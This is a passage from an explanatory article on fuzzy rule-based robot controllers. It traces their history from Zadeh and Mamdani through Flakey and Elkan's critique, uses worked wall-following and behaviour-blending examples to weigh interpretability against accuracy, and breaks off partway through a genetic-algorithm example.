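# Fuzzy rule-based robot controllers and the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy

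## How a fuzzy rule-based controller turns readings into commands

A fuzzy rule-based controller is a program that controls a machine using if-then rules written in ordinary words, such as "if the wall is near, turn left". A reading can partly match more than one word. For example, a wall 35 cm away can count as near to degree 0.3 and as a suitable distance to degree 0.7, and the controller mixes the commands for the two words according to those degrees. Engineers first used such controllers in the 1970s, on a laboratory steam engine and in industrial plants, and later used them on mobile robots.

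Accuracy is how closely a controller achieves the wanted behaviour. Interpretability is how easily a person can read the controller and predict what it will do. Rules written in words seemed to offer both. Engineers wrote the early rules by hand and later used genetic algorithms (search programs that breed and select candidate solutions) to produce them, but the more accurate controllers that resulted were often harder to read. The conflict arises from how the controller works, specifically who defines the words, how many rules there are, and whether a rule ends in a word or a formula.

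### Fuzzy sets and labels

An ordinary set has a sharp boundary. If "near" means under 25 cm, a wall at 24.9 cm is near and a wall at 25.1 cm is not. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, removed this boundary by defining a fuzzy set with a membership function, a curve that gives every object a degree of membership between 0 and 1. For the set of numbers much greater than 1, he gave 5 a degree of 0.01, 10 a degree of 0.2, 100 a degree of 0.95 and 500 a degree of 1. He called such a description precise, "albeit subjective". The curve is exact once someone has drawn it, but its shape depends only on that person's judgement, so a tuning algorithm can later change it without violating the theory.

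A degree of membership expresses how well a word fits a measurement, not a probability. If a robot measures 35 cm to a wall, "near to degree 0.3" means that "near" fits that distance only partly, and implies no doubt that the wall is there. Zadeh informally described a fuzzy set as "a class with unsharp boundaries" in a later note on his paper.

Zadeh combined fuzzy sets with simple arithmetic, taking the smaller of two degrees of membership for "and", the larger for "or", and one minus the degree for "not". He also defined an alternative to the minimum, the algebraic product, which multiplies the two degrees and never exceeds the minimum. The choice between the minimum and the product changes what a robot does.

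Eight years later, Zadeh (1973) introduced the linguistic variable in *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems*. Its values are words or phrases, each of which labels a fuzzy set. Height, for instance, can be tall, not tall or very tall. Zadeh modelled qualifiers such as "very" as operations on the set's curve. One of these, concentration, squares every degree, so a wall that is near to degree 0.3 would be "very near" to degree 0.09. He also wrote the relation between two variables as a list of statements of the form "if x is small then y is large", the form a controller's rules still have.

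Zadeh argued for using words instead of numbers because, as a system grows more complex, people lose the ability to describe it in statements that are both precise and significant. He had in mind human affairs such as economics, management, psychology and medicine, and thought established mathematics had already done well with mechanical systems. Yet the idea became known through its use on a steam engine.

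For a robot the designer usually lays several labels over each variable. The number of labels is the variable's granularity. The commonest layout is a row of triangles in which each label reaches degree 1 at its own peak and falls in a straight line to 0 at the peaks of its neighbours. For a label with its peak at c, a left neighbour at a and a right neighbour at b, the degree at a reading x is

(x − a) / (c − a) for x between a and c, and (b − x) / (b − c) for x between c and b,

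and 0 elsewhere. The degrees at any reading then add up to 1, which makes the layout a strong partition. Two useful facts follow. At most two labels of a variable apply at once, and at the peak of a label that label alone applies. Mucientes, Alcalá-Fdez and colleagues (2010), in *A case study for learning behaviors in mobile robotics*, spaced the triangles evenly, so the designer had to choose only the range of each variable and its number of labels.

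### The steam engine

Assilian, a doctoral student at Queen Mary College in London, was trying to get learning controllers to run a model steam engine built in the college workshop. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems*, Assilian reports that the controllers converged slowly and poorly when a human operator taught them. Assilian thought this was because the operator and the machine could not communicate in language, and turned to Zadeh's fuzzy logic to make that possible.

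The operator's rules of thumb then became the program. *Application of fuzzy algorithms for control of simple dynamic plant* (Mamdani, 1974) described the controller as an interpreter that held rules written as fuzzy conditional statements and executed them while the engine ran. The better-known account is *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (Mamdani and Assilian, 1999), a reprint of their 1975 paper. They had meant to study how a person might interact with a learning controller, but found that the strategy in words, without any learning, was "far better than expected". They based that remark on a comparison with a conventional digital controller that Assilian had designed for the same engine, and the two performed about equally well.

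Industry tried the method almost at once. In *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning* (Mamdani and Gaines, 1976), the proceedings of a London workshop held that January, Carter and Hague of the British Steel Corporation reported a trial at a sinter plant, where a controller adds water to a mix of iron ore and coke. Fuzzy control cut the standard deviation of the mix's permeability by 40 per cent compared with manual operation. On a second occasion, without tuning, it cut it by 23 per cent. The plant's existing two-term controller had achieved 33 per cent in a similar trial and 20 to 40 per cent in ordinary use. The fuzzy controller therefore performed about as well as the existing one on a noisy, non-linear plant, but not clearly better.

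### A wall-following robot, worked through

A mobile robot commonly has a planning layer, which chooses routes, and a reactive layer of behaviours, each of which controls the robot in real time for one task. Wall following is a standard behaviour, and Mucientes and colleagues gave the usual reasons for making its controller fuzzy: people and furniture move, sensors are unreliable, and motors never execute commands exactly.

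For example, a robot with a wall on its right might need to stay 50 cm from it. A simple controller for this task has two inputs, distance and heading, and one output, turning speed. Distance has the labels near, suitable and far, with peaks at 0, 50 and 100 cm. Heading is the angle between the robot and the wall, and is positive when the robot is approaching the wall. Its labels are away, parallel and toward, with peaks at −45, 0 and +45 degrees. Turning speed is positive to the left, away from the wall. Its five labels are sharp right, right, straight, left and sharp left, centred on −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40 degrees per second. *Quick Design of Fuzzy Controllers With Good Interpretability in Mobile Robotics* (Mucientes and Casillas, 2007) uses the same sign convention for heading, but its controller has four inputs (distance to the right-hand wall, a quotient that locates the robot between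 the two walls of a corridor, speed and heading) and two outputs (acceleration and turning speed).

Three labels for distance and three for heading make nine combinations, and the rule base has one rule for each. The last column of the table gives the degree to which each rule applies when the robot reads 35 cm and +9 degrees.

| Rule | If distance is | and heading is | then turn | Centre (degrees per second to the left) | Degree at 35 cm, +9° |
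|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | near | away | straight | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | near | parallel | left | 20 | 0.3 |
| 3 | near | toward | sharp left | 40 | 0.2 |
| 4 | suitable | away | right | −20 | 0 |
| 5 | suitable | parallel | straight | 0 | 0.7 |
| 6 | suitable | toward | left | 20 | 0.2 |
| 7 | far | away | sharp right | −40 | 0 |
| 8 | far | parallel | right | −20 | 0 |
| 9 | far | toward | straight | 0 | 0 |

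The controller first converts each reading into degrees of membership in fuzzy sets. A distance of 35 cm has membership (50 − 35)/50 = 0.3 in "near" and 35/50 = 0.7 in "suitable". A heading of +9° has membership (45 − 9)/45 = 0.8 in "parallel" and 9/45 = 0.2 in "toward". Membership is 0 in both the distance set "far" and the heading set "away".

Next the controller finds how strongly each rule applies, or fires. Each rule joins its two conditions with "and", so the controller takes the smaller of the two degrees. Rule 2 fires at min(0.3, 0.8) = 0.3, rule 3 at min(0.3, 0.2) = 0.2, rule 5 at min(0.7, 0.8) = 0.7 and rule 6 at min(0.7, 0.2) = 0.2. The other five do not fire.

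Last, it turns four conclusions into one command. It replaces each conclusion by the centre of its label and takes the average, weighted by the degrees of firing:

(0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 20) / (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.2) = 18 / 1.4 ≈ 12.9.

The robot turns left at about 12.9 degrees per second. Mucientes and colleagues used the same minimum and average, with an optional extra weight for each rule.

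Then the cycle repeats. In Mucientes and Casillas's trials, ten control cycles took 3.3 seconds, so each lasted about a third of a second. After one cycle at 12.9 degrees per second, the heading has dropped to about +5 degrees, and a robot moving at 30 cm per second has drifted to about 34 cm from the wall. The same calculation now gives a turn rate of 10.7 degrees per second. The turn slows as the robot straightens, even though there is no specific rule for slowing it.

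Suppose the labels had sharp boundaries, with "near" ending at 25 cm and "parallel" covering everything within 22.5 degrees. At 35 cm and +9 degrees, the robot would drive straight on, still approaching the wall, and at 24.9 cm it would abruptly start turning at 20 degrees per second. With overlapping labels, the command changes gradually from one rule's conclusion to the next.

### The words do not fix the number

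That arithmetic depends on choices the table does not show. If the product replaces the minimum, the four rules fire at 0.24, 0.06, 0.56 and 0.14, which add up to 1, and the command is exactly 10 degrees per second.

That round number is no accident. Each conclusion in the table is the sum of a part for distance (+20 for near, 0 for suitable, −20 for far) and a part for heading (−20 for away, 0 for parallel, +20 for toward). With strong partitions and the product, the average of such a table reduces to a straight-line formula:

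turn = 0.4 × (50 − distance) + 0.44 × heading.

With the product, the nine rules amount to a plain proportional controller, which any control engineer could write in one line. The table also lets a designer depart from proportional control in particular situations. For example, to make the robot turn harder when it is close to the wall and heading for it, the designer can change rule 3 from 40 to 60 and leave the other eight alone.

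Another variant uses fuzzy sets as conclusions again. The TU Delft textbook *Knowledge-Based Control Systems* names this method, max-min inference, after Mamdani and distinguishes it from the singleton model, in which every conclusion is a single number. In max-min inference, the controller cuts off each conclusion's triangle at the rule's degree of firing, overlays the cut triangles and finds the centre of gravity of the area under the highest outline. In the example, two rules have the conclusion "left", with degrees of firing of 0.3 and 0.2, and only the 0.3 affects the result. If the turn labels form a strong partition from −40 to 40, the output is about 7.2 degrees per second.

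The same nine rules therefore give 12.9, 10 or 7.2, depending on the arithmetic used to apply them. From the table alone, a reader could predict a gentle left turn but not the number. A fuzzy controller is therefore readable only in its general tendency, unless the reader also knows the arithmetic and the position of every peak.

### Rules that end in a formula

The rules in the table are Mamdani rules: the conclusion is a label. Takagi and Sugeno (1985), in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control*, kept the fuzzy conditions and made the conclusion a linear formula of the inputs. They showed how to identify such a model from recorded inputs and outputs, and applied it to a water-cleaning process and to a converter in steel-making. Engineers call the result a Takagi-Sugeno-Kang rule, or TSK rule. Rule 2 of the example in both forms:

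- **Mamdani:** if distance is near and heading is parallel, then turn left.
- **TSK:** if distance is near and heading is parallel, then turn = 20 − 0.4 × distance + 0.5 × heading.

The coefficients in the second version are invented for illustration. When the robot is touching the wall and parallel to it, the formula gives 20, the same value as "left". At 35 cm and +9 degrees it gives 20 − 14 + 4.5 = 10.5. If the other rules keep their constants, the controller's command drops from 12.9 to 10.8.

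A reader now has to calculate what the robot does when it is near the wall and parallel to it, instead of reading the answer from a rule. For example, when the robot is at 40 cm with a heading of −20 degrees, rule 2 still fires, at 0.2, but its formula gives 20 − 16 − 10 = −6, a right turn toward the wall. This is reasonable, since the robot is drifting away, but nobody would guess it from a rule whose condition is that the wall is near. There are also more values to read, since an 80-rule base with four inputs and two outputs has 160 one-word conclusions in Mamdani form and 800 coefficients in TSK form.

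In exchange, the designer can replace many Mamdani rules with one TSK rule. The straight-line formula above, with no conditions, replaces the whole nine-rule table under the product. Formulas are also easier to fit to data than words are, and they allow mathematical proofs about the controller, which early fuzzy control lacked. At the workshop that Mamdani and Gaines recorded, a participant named Hammond worried that fuzzy controllers had no stability theory, meaning no way to show that the controlled system would settle instead of oscillating or running away. Mamdani replied that stability proofs depend on a mathematical model that is itself inexact, that rules drawn from common sense could not produce a runaway, and that an engineer could cure an oscillation by adjusting the rules. *Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Systems*, a textbook chapter, lists stability proofs for certain closed-loop systems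 among the advantages of the TSK form, and gives as its drawback that it is less intuitive than Mamdani's. The chapter also notes that, strictly, Mamdani systems are a special case of TSK systems. In the worked example, once the controller replaces "left" with 20, it is averaging formulas that are constants.

Sources disagree on how much readability the Takagi-Sugeno form loses. IEEE's reference page *Takagi-Sugeno model* describes the form as keeping the interpretability of fuzzy rules while allowing formal stability analysis. Riid and Rüstern (2005), in *Identification of Numerically Accurate First-Order Takagi-Sugeno Systems with Interpretable Local Models*, treated interpretability as a problem for Takagi-Sugeno systems with linear formulas and looked for the cause in interpolation. Where two rules overlap, the output follows neither formula, so a person who understands each rule may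 still misjudge the blend. To keep the original model readable, they added a correcting model, which they admitted was essentially a black box.

Mucientes and colleagues graded four learning methods for robot controllers, rating their plain Mamdani method "excellent" for interpretability and their TSK method "poor". The grades are their own classification, and the two methods differ in several ways. The Mamdani method used shared labels, so "near" had the same definition in every rule. In the TSK method, each rule had its own fuzzy sets, which an evolutionary algorithm then adjusted. A TSK controller with shared labels would still express its conditions in common words, and only its conclusions would not be in words, so the "poor" grade does not apply to it without further argument.

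### Why the rule base grows so fast

A complete rule base needs one rule for every combination of input labels, so its size is the product of the label counts:

number of rules = n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ, where nᵢ is the number of labels of input i.

Two inputs with three labels each give nine rules. The wall-following controllers of Mucientes and colleagues mostly had four inputs with 4, 2, 5 and 2 labels, which gives 80 rules. Four inputs with seven labels each give 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 rules, and a fifth input with seven labels would raise that to 16,807. Adding labels or sensors can in principle improve a controller, but it also multiplies the number of rules a person has to read.

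The same growth makes it impractical to design a rule base by hand. In the 80-rule case, each of the two outputs had nine labels, so each rule had 81 possible conclusions and there were 81⁸⁰ complete rule bases, or roughly 5 × 10¹⁵². No one can compare them all, which is a large part of why engineers turned to automatic search.

With strong partitions, at most two labels per input apply at any moment, so a computer handling four inputs has to apply at most 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules, whether the rule base holds 80 rules or 2,401. At the 1976 workshop, Mamdani remarked that a fuzzy controller needed only a memory holding a look-up table, not the full facilities of a microprocessor.

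A designer can also leave rules out. Mucientes and Casillas let their learning method choose "no rule" for any combination of input labels and penalized long rule bases. The resulting wall-following controller had 52 rules. They set the acceleration and turning speed to zero when no rule fires, so the robot continues straight at its current speed. A person reading such a rule base also has to remember this default, because it isn't listed among the rules.

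### Why engineers expected the rules to be readable

Mucientes and Casillas argued that when people can easily understand a robot's actions, they can more easily find errors made during design or learning. In their argument, this understanding depends first on a shared vocabulary. They used triangles of the same shape for all their labels, spread them evenly over the range, and gave each label the same meaning in every rule. A reader can therefore learn what "near" covers once instead of looking up a new curve for each rule.

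They conceded that a large number of rules is hard to interpret even when every rule is in plain words. They read their own 52 rules in eight groups, one for each pairing of right-hand distance with position in the corridor. For example, when both walls are close, the rules bring the robot parallel and slow it down, and when the right-hand wall is very far, the rules turn the robot toward it and accelerate. They summarized the eight groups as getting to the right distance, then going fast if possible, then lining up with the wall. This summary is about as long as a person could keep in mind, but the people who wrote it had also chosen the inputs, labels and scoring that shaped the rules.

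The remaining reason is that each rule has a local effect. In the worked example, rule 2 fires only when the distance is under 50 cm and the heading is between −45 and +45 degrees. Changing its conclusion from 20 to 40 raises the command at 35 cm and +9 degrees from 12.9 to 17.1, but changes nothing at 50 cm or more. An engineer who sees the robot misbehave close to the wall therefore knows which rules to inspect, and can correct them without upsetting its behaviour elsewhere. A formula with global coefficients or a neural network does not guarantee that a correction will stay local.

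With two inputs, an engineer can draw these regions on paper. Gaines proposed something similar at the 1976 workshop, marking the area each rule controls on a map of the system's states and then tracing the system's path across it. Kickert objected that such a map is practical only in two dimensions, whereas instability becomes important only in systems of third order and above. The wall-following robot has the same difficulty because it has four inputs. Each rule governs a four-dimensional box, up to sixteen boxes overlap at any reading, and the command is an average over all the overlapping boxes.

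## Hand-written fuzzy rules on mobile robots, 1985 to 1997

In 1985 Sugeno and Nishida built a fuzzy controller that drove a model car along a track between two walls. One rotating sonar sensor measured the distances to the walls, and the controller ran on an onboard 8080 microprocessor. Like the builders of the steam-engine controller, they took their rules from a person, by watching a human driver. Saffiotti's survey *The uses of fuzzy logic in autonomous robot navigation* (1997) placed the car among the first reported uses of fuzzy control on a mobile robot.

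The car moved at 1.7 cm per second. Sugeno and Nishida found the results encouraging but warned that sensor errors could disrupt the controller. Later experiments seem to have raised the speed but not fixed this weakness. Shortly afterwards, Takeuchi and colleagues built an obstacle-avoiding robot that used a video camera, and developed its rules through experiments on a simulator. They were satisfied with its performance, although errors in the vision system sometimes made it fail.

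Better rules would not have prevented these failures. Overlapping labels keep a small error in a reading from causing a large error in the command, but they do not correct a reading that is badly wrong. Suppose the wall-following robot of the earlier example is 35 cm from the wall with a heading of +9 degrees, and a stray echo makes the sonar read 100 cm. "Far" then applies to degree 1, and the nine rules, though each is sensible, turn the robot toward the wall at 16 degrees per second, and it hits the wall.

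### Flakey: one small rule set for each task

Unlike a car driving between two walls, an office robot often has to reach a room, avoid people and get through doorways at the same time. A designer can write a single rule base whose conditions cover all the goals, or a separate rule base for each goal and a way to merge their outputs. If path following and obstacle avoidance each need two inputs with three labels per input, the single rule base has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rules, while the two separate ones have 9 + 9 = 18 in total.

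Saffiotti preferred a single rule base when the goals interact strongly, because its rules can deal with the interaction explicitly. He expected separate rule bases to be easier to write and debug when there are many inputs. However, a reader won't find a rule in them for what the robot does when the goals conflict.

SRI International, the Californian research institute that had built the early mobile robot Shakey, gave its robot Flakey a small controller, or behaviour, for each task, each with its own rule base. In *A Fuzzy Controller For Flakey, An Autonomous Mobile Robot*, Saffiotti, Ruspini and Konolige (1993) described the aim as blending the pursuit of goals, such as heading for a location, with reactions to obstacles the robot had not known about.

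**Condensing the sensor data.** Flakey had a stereo camera system, a laser range-finder and a buffer that held the last 50 sonar measurements. A rule base with one input per measurement would be impractically large, so the program computed a few fuzzy variables from the raw data, such as "obstacle close on the right", and the rules used only those. One avoidance rule, in effect, turned the robot sharp left if an obstacle was close on the right and there was none on the left. Pin and Watanabe did the same on another robot, reducing 24 sonar readings to left, centre and right. With three labels per input, 24 inputs would need about 282 billion rules, while three inputs need 27. However, condensing the data moves some of the controller's meaning into the code that computes the variables, where a person reading the rules won't see it.

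In *A Fuzzy Controller for Flakey, the Robot*, Saffiotti, Helft and colleagues attached to each goal a function that rates every possible action by how desirable it is for that goal in the current situation, so the rules of a behaviour don't choose a single turning speed. The function for following a corridor might rate "straight" at 1, a gentle turn at 0.5 and a sharp turn at 0.

**Deciding which behaviours apply.** Each behaviour has a context, itself a fuzzy condition. Corridor following applies when Flakey is near the corridor, and door crossing when it is close to the door. Two context rules are enough for travelling to a target among obstacles:

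- if an obstacle is close, then Avoid-Obstacle;
- if no obstacle is close, then Go-To-Target.

The degree to which the condition is true sets the strength of the behaviour. If "an obstacle is close" is true to degree 0.7, avoidance runs at strength 0.7 and target seeking runs at 0.3 at the same time.

The controller merges the weighted ratings of all active behaviours before picking one command. Saffiotti insisted on this order because a behaviour that outputs only a single command discards its ratings of the alternatives, one of which might have suited the other behaviours too.

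A longer list of context rules amounts to a plan. For example, to reach room 5, the robot follows corridor 1 to corridor 2, follows corridor 2 until it is close to door 5, and then crosses the door, avoiding obstacles throughout. A standard planning program generated these lists from a rough map of which places connect to which, so the SRI team did not have to write them by hand. The plans had the same if-then form as the rules that steered the wheels.

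### What happens when two behaviours conflict

Saffiotti, Ruspini and Konolige (1994), in *Robust execution of robot plans using fuzzy logic*, called the resolution of conflicts between simultaneous goals a major problem in designing such a controller. Saffiotti's survey explains the blending in words. A formula for a closely related scheme, behaviour modulation, comes from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where Tunstel, in *Fuzzy Behavior Modulation with Threshold Activation for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, designed a controller for a small planetary rover:

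u* = ∫ u · Σₚ αₚ μₚ(u) du / ∫ Σₚ αₚ μₚ(u) du

Here u is a possible command, μₚ(u) is the degree to which behaviour p recommends it, αₚ is that behaviour's activation level, and the sums run over all behaviours. The controller scales each behaviour's ratings by its activation level, adds the results, and takes the centre of gravity of the total.

The two schemes differ in where the activation level comes from. On Flakey, it is the degree to which the context is true. On Tunstel's rover, an activation rule ends in a label, such as "activation is high", and a further round of fuzzy inference turns that label into a number between 0 and 1.

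In this example, a robot has an obstacle close on its right, to degree 0.7, and its target also lies to the right. The ratings below are invented. The robot can turn at only five speeds, so sums replace the integrals. Speeds are in degrees per second, with left positive.

| Turning speed | −40 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid-Obstacle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Go-To-Target | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
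| Total, weighted 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

The centre of gravity of the bottom row is 23 / 1.65 ≈ 13.9, so the robot turns left, away from the obstacle, but less sharply than it would with avoidance alone. As it clears the obstacle and "close" falls to 0.3, the same calculation gives a right turn of about 7 degrees per second, toward the target, without a separate rule for the changeover.

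The weights in the context rules do not fully determine the blended command, however. On its own, Avoid-Obstacle would command 33.3 to the left and Go-To-Target 20 to the right. Averaging those commands with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 17.3 to the left, but the formula gives 13.9 because it also weights each behaviour by the sum of its ratings, which is 1.5 for avoidance and 2 for target seeking. A behaviour that tolerates a wide range of commands therefore has more influence than its context rule indicates, and a person who has read only the context rules would not guess that.

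A worse case occurs when the obstacle is dead ahead. The avoidance rules now rate both sides equally, giving the five speeds 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The target lies slightly to the left, so the target-seeking rules give them 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the formula gives 2.9 degrees per second to the left, which steers the robot almost straight at the obstacle even though the avoidance rules rated straight ahead at 0. The left and right turns nearly cancel when averaged, a problem that is not apparent from reading either rule set alone.

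Designers knew about this problem and disagreed over how to fix it. Yen and Pfluger, in *A Fuzzy Logic Based Robot Navigation System*, took the smaller of the two ratings at each direction instead of adding them, so that a command had to be both desired and allowed. In the example, this leaves ratings of 0.5 at 20 and 40, and the robot turns left at 30. But if the target is also straight ahead, taking the minimum can leave two equal humps, one on each side, whose average is again straight ahead. Yen and Pfluger therefore split the result into regions and averaged only the largest.

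The Flakey team kept the ordinary centre of gravity and made the designer responsible for writing behaviours whose ratings have a single peak. Pin and Watanabe asked the designer to state which behaviour dominates in every possible conflict. Saffiotti explained that both approaches rely on careful design to keep contradictions out of a rule set, rather than on arbitrary mathematics to hide them afterwards. This is better for a reader, who can find the decision in the design, but it adds to the designer's work. *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) describes the Thinking Cap, a later system from Saffiotti's group that computed a degree of conflict between the running behaviours every 100 milliseconds and used it in judging whether the current plan was still adequate.

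Tunstel's simulated rover got stuck in a similar way. Using two behaviours, hazard avoidance and driving to a waypoint, it crossed a field of blocks, but the same controller deadlocked in a field of randomly scattered rocks. Tunstel then added a threshold to each behaviour, so that a behaviour had no influence if its scaled output was too weak. With thresholds of 0.5 for avoidance and 0.0025 for the waypoint, found by trial and error, the rover got through the rocks.

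He presented this as a preliminary result from low-fidelity simulations on flat ground, and one rescued run is little evidence of how often the thresholds would help. He also conceded that thresholds are hard to choose and that each added behaviour makes this harder. The thresholds make the controller harder to read, since 0.0025 was chosen because it worked and, unlike "Avoid hazards when they are close", has no plain meaning to a reader.

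### What ran on real robots

Saffiotti and colleagues reported experiments in which Flakey planned and carried out navigation tasks in an unmodified office during normal work, using only a sparse map with approximate distances. In July 1992 the robot came second at the first robot competition of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in San Jose. The winner, CARMEL, was highly engineered and needed some changes to its surroundings. One judge called Flakey the "only robot I felt I could sit or lie down in front of", and then did so.

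Other fuzzy robots also did well in competitions. Saffiotti lists MARGE, from North Carolina State University, which won the office-rearrangement event at the 1993 AAAI competition, and a team of SRI's Pioneer robots, which won an event in 1996. These results show that complete robots with fuzzy behaviours could work outside the laboratory. However, the sensors, map, planner and skill of the team also affect competition results, so the wins don't measure how much the fuzzy rules contributed. None of these results compares a fuzzy controller with a non-fuzzy one on the same robot, and the Flakey reports give no collision rates or tracking errors for other teams to compare against.

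Many other systems never ran on a real robot. Yen and Pfluger tested theirs on a simulated robot with five to ten range sensors. Two fuzzy controllers for following a straight line, one with a stability proof, also ran only in simulation, and Isik's early path-tracking proposal included no experimental results. Ollero and colleagues did try two fuzzy path-tracking methods on a real robot, with good results. Tunstel also ran his modulation scheme on a real robot, LOBOT, but tested the thresholds he added later only in simulation.

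### What designers claimed, and what they complained of

Yen and Pfluger wrote that their controller was easily understandable and therefore easier to create and maintain. They attributed this to the nature of fuzzy logic and reported no test with readers. Saffiotti claimed, more cautiously, that the if-then format makes it easy for the person writing the rules to produce simple, effective behaviours without a complex mathematical model. He also reported that authors had noted that fuzzy behaviours moved from one robot to another with few changes, and that interpolation between rules gave smooth motion that degraded gradually as sensor data got worse.

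The lack of a mathematical model was also the main complaint about fuzzy controllers. Without one, a designer cannot use the classical methods for deriving a controller, and cannot guarantee that it will behave as intended except by trying it out. Designers typically got both the rules and the membership functions by questioning someone who knew how to control the system, then debugged and tuned them by trial and error. Saffiotti judged that whether this took less effort than building a model depended on the task. Some researchers had already tried to avoid the questioning by recording a human operator's actions, as Sugeno and Nishida had done, or by letting a program learn the rules.

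Designers also tuned the operators that combined information. Saffiotti complained that they had little guidance on which ones to use, and that most chose by intuition or by testing. As the wall-following example showed, that choice changes the robot's command, so it partly determined what the written rules did. Saffiotti also thought that a degree of membership had a less secure meaning than a probability, which has a well-defined operational interpretation.

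Although Saffiotti had worked on Flakey himself, he listed cases that favor other methods over fuzzy logic. He wrote that engineers may prefer classical control theory for its formal tools when its assumptions hold, and that they should use probability theory when the uncertainty comes from a random process with known probabilities. That leaves fuzzy rules for cases where a person knows roughly what to do but nobody has a good model, and he argued that robots in unmodified buildings often face such cases.

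### Did the fuzziness matter?

By then, Elkan (1993) had made a sharper criticism in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*. He asked why a method with contested foundations worked so well in machines, and argued that the fuzzy logic was not the reason. A revised version, Elkan, Berenji and colleagues (1994), appeared under the same title in the magazine *IEEE Expert*, together with replies from other researchers.

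Elkan attacked the foundations of fuzzy logic with a short theorem. In ordinary logic, "not (A and not B)" means the same as "B, or (not A and not B)". If A has a degree of truth of 0.2 and B has 0.4, Zadeh's operations (minimum for "and", maximum for "or", one-minus for "not") give the first expression 1 − min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.8 and the second max(0.4, min(0.8, 0.6)) = 0.6. If the two expressions must be equally true, A and B cannot have those degrees. Elkan proved that, in general, B's degree must then equal either A's degree or one minus A's degree, rather than taking any value from 0 to 1.

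Defenders of fuzzy logic rejected the theorem's premise, because fuzzy logic does not have to treat as equivalent everything that classical logic does. Dubois and Prade had already published a similar result without taking it as a refutation, and Hamid Berenji, of NASA's Ames Research Center, called the theorem irrelevant to fuzzy logic. More than a decade later, Bělohlávek and Klir (2007) were still responding to it in *On Elkan's theorems*. The dispute hardly matters for robots, as Elkan himself said, because nobody uses such equivalences to rewrite a controller's rules, and the controller's conclusions are not used in long chains of inference.

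Elkan found that nearly all the fuzzy controllers in use shared five features. They had fewer than 100 rules, often fewer than 20. No rule used another's conclusion. The rules linked sensor readings directly to motor settings, without a causal model of the machine. People or learning algorithms then tuned the numbers in the rules. The controllers also, by definition, used fuzzy operators. Elkan gave as a good example a later paper by Sugeno and colleagues on steering a model car by spoken instructions.

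Elkan argued that all these features except the fuzzy operators were vital because together they solve the credit assignment problem, which is working out what part of a system to change when one can observe only its overall performance. With few rules, there is little to search through. Because readings lead directly to commands, changing one rule has a local effect that an engineer can see. Numerical parameters allow small corrections, and repeated trials show whether each correction helped. He concluded that other rule formalisms with adjustable numbers should work equally well, and cited one that had already controlled a simulated spacecraft.

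Berenji replied that fuzzy controllers need fewer rules because each fuzzy label covers a wide range of readings and interpolation fills the gaps between rules. He also denied that the controllers were shallow, citing Sugeno's helicopter and SRI's robot, where several levels of reasoning determine which rules apply before the controller blends their outputs. Saffiotti likewise cited such hierarchies in response to the criticism that fuzzy control does not scale.

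Flakey supports each side in part. It did far more than follow a wall, and its context rules are a real second layer. But each of its behaviours is a small rule set of the kind Elkan described, and the context rules added the conflicts seen in the previous examples, which cannot be found by reading any one rule set. Berenji argued that depth is a poor measure of complexity, since engineers often compile two levels of rules into one to save computing time. The compiled rules have longer conditions, however, so a reader has more to keep in mind.

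Among the other replies, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought Elkan's point applied to much of AI. He recalled an experiment on Mycin, a rule-based program for medical diagnosis that attached a certainty factor to each rule. When Cooper and Clancey made those factors much coarser, the program solved the same cases just as well, so the knowledge in the rules had mattered more than the method of calculating certainty. In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk later rejected Elkan's division between controllers, where fuzzy logic succeeds, and expert systems, where it supposedly cannot. He added that rejecting this division did not by itself justify using fuzzy logic, and that its supporters still needed to give a positive argument for it.

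Elkan and Berenji agreed that numbers that blend rules smoothly are useful, but disagreed over whether fuzzy set theory deserved the credit. Comparing fuzzy rules with another kind of weighted rules on the same robot, tuned with equal effort, could have narrowed their disagreement, but neither reported such an experiment. The properties in Elkan's explanation (few rules, no chaining and local effects) also make a controller readable, though he did not draw that conclusion. Making a rule base larger or deeper can therefore make it harder both to tune and to read.

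## Genetic algorithms that wrote and tuned the rules, 1991 to 2007

Elkan had argued that fuzzy controllers worked because an engineer could change a rule or a number, run the machine and see whether the change helped. A computer can repeat this cycle thousands of times on a simulated machine, and from 1991 researchers used genetic algorithms to do so.

A genetic algorithm is a search procedure modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, each written as a string of numbers (a chromosome), and gives each one a score (its fitness). High scorers get more copies in the next generation than low scorers (selection), pairs of strings swap parts (crossover), and a few numbers change at random (mutation). The cycle repeats, often for dozens or hundreds of generations. Akbarzadeh-T, Kumbla and colleagues (2000), in *Soft computing for autonomous robotic systems*, pointed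 out that mutation is necessary because selection and crossover can only rearrange what the first population contained. The method needs only a score for each candidate, so it works even without a formula linking the rules to the robot's performance.

### One round on the nine-rule table

The wall-following robot's rule table can be written as a string by giving each turn label a digit: 1 for sharp right, 2 for right, 3 for straight, 4 for left and 5 for sharp left. The conclusions of rules 1 to 9 then give 345 234 123. The conditions need no digits because each digit's position identifies its rule. There are 5⁹ = 1,953,125 possible strings.

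A robotics study would normally score each string by letting a simulated robot drive with it. Four readings with known right answers keep the arithmetic shorter. At 25 cm and parallel to the wall, the robot should turn left at 10 degrees per second, and at 75 cm and parallel, right at 10. At 50 cm it should turn left at 10 if it is heading 22.5 degrees toward the wall, and right at 10 if it is heading 22.5 degrees away. Let the fitness be 100 minus the sum of the four errors. Here is an invented population of four strings:

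| String | Errors at the four readings | Fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 345 332 413 | 0, 10, 20, 10 | 60 | 33% |
| B: 124 234 521 | 20, 0, 0, 0 | 80 | 44% |
| C: 531 443 252 | 0, 40, 0, 30 | 30 | 17% |
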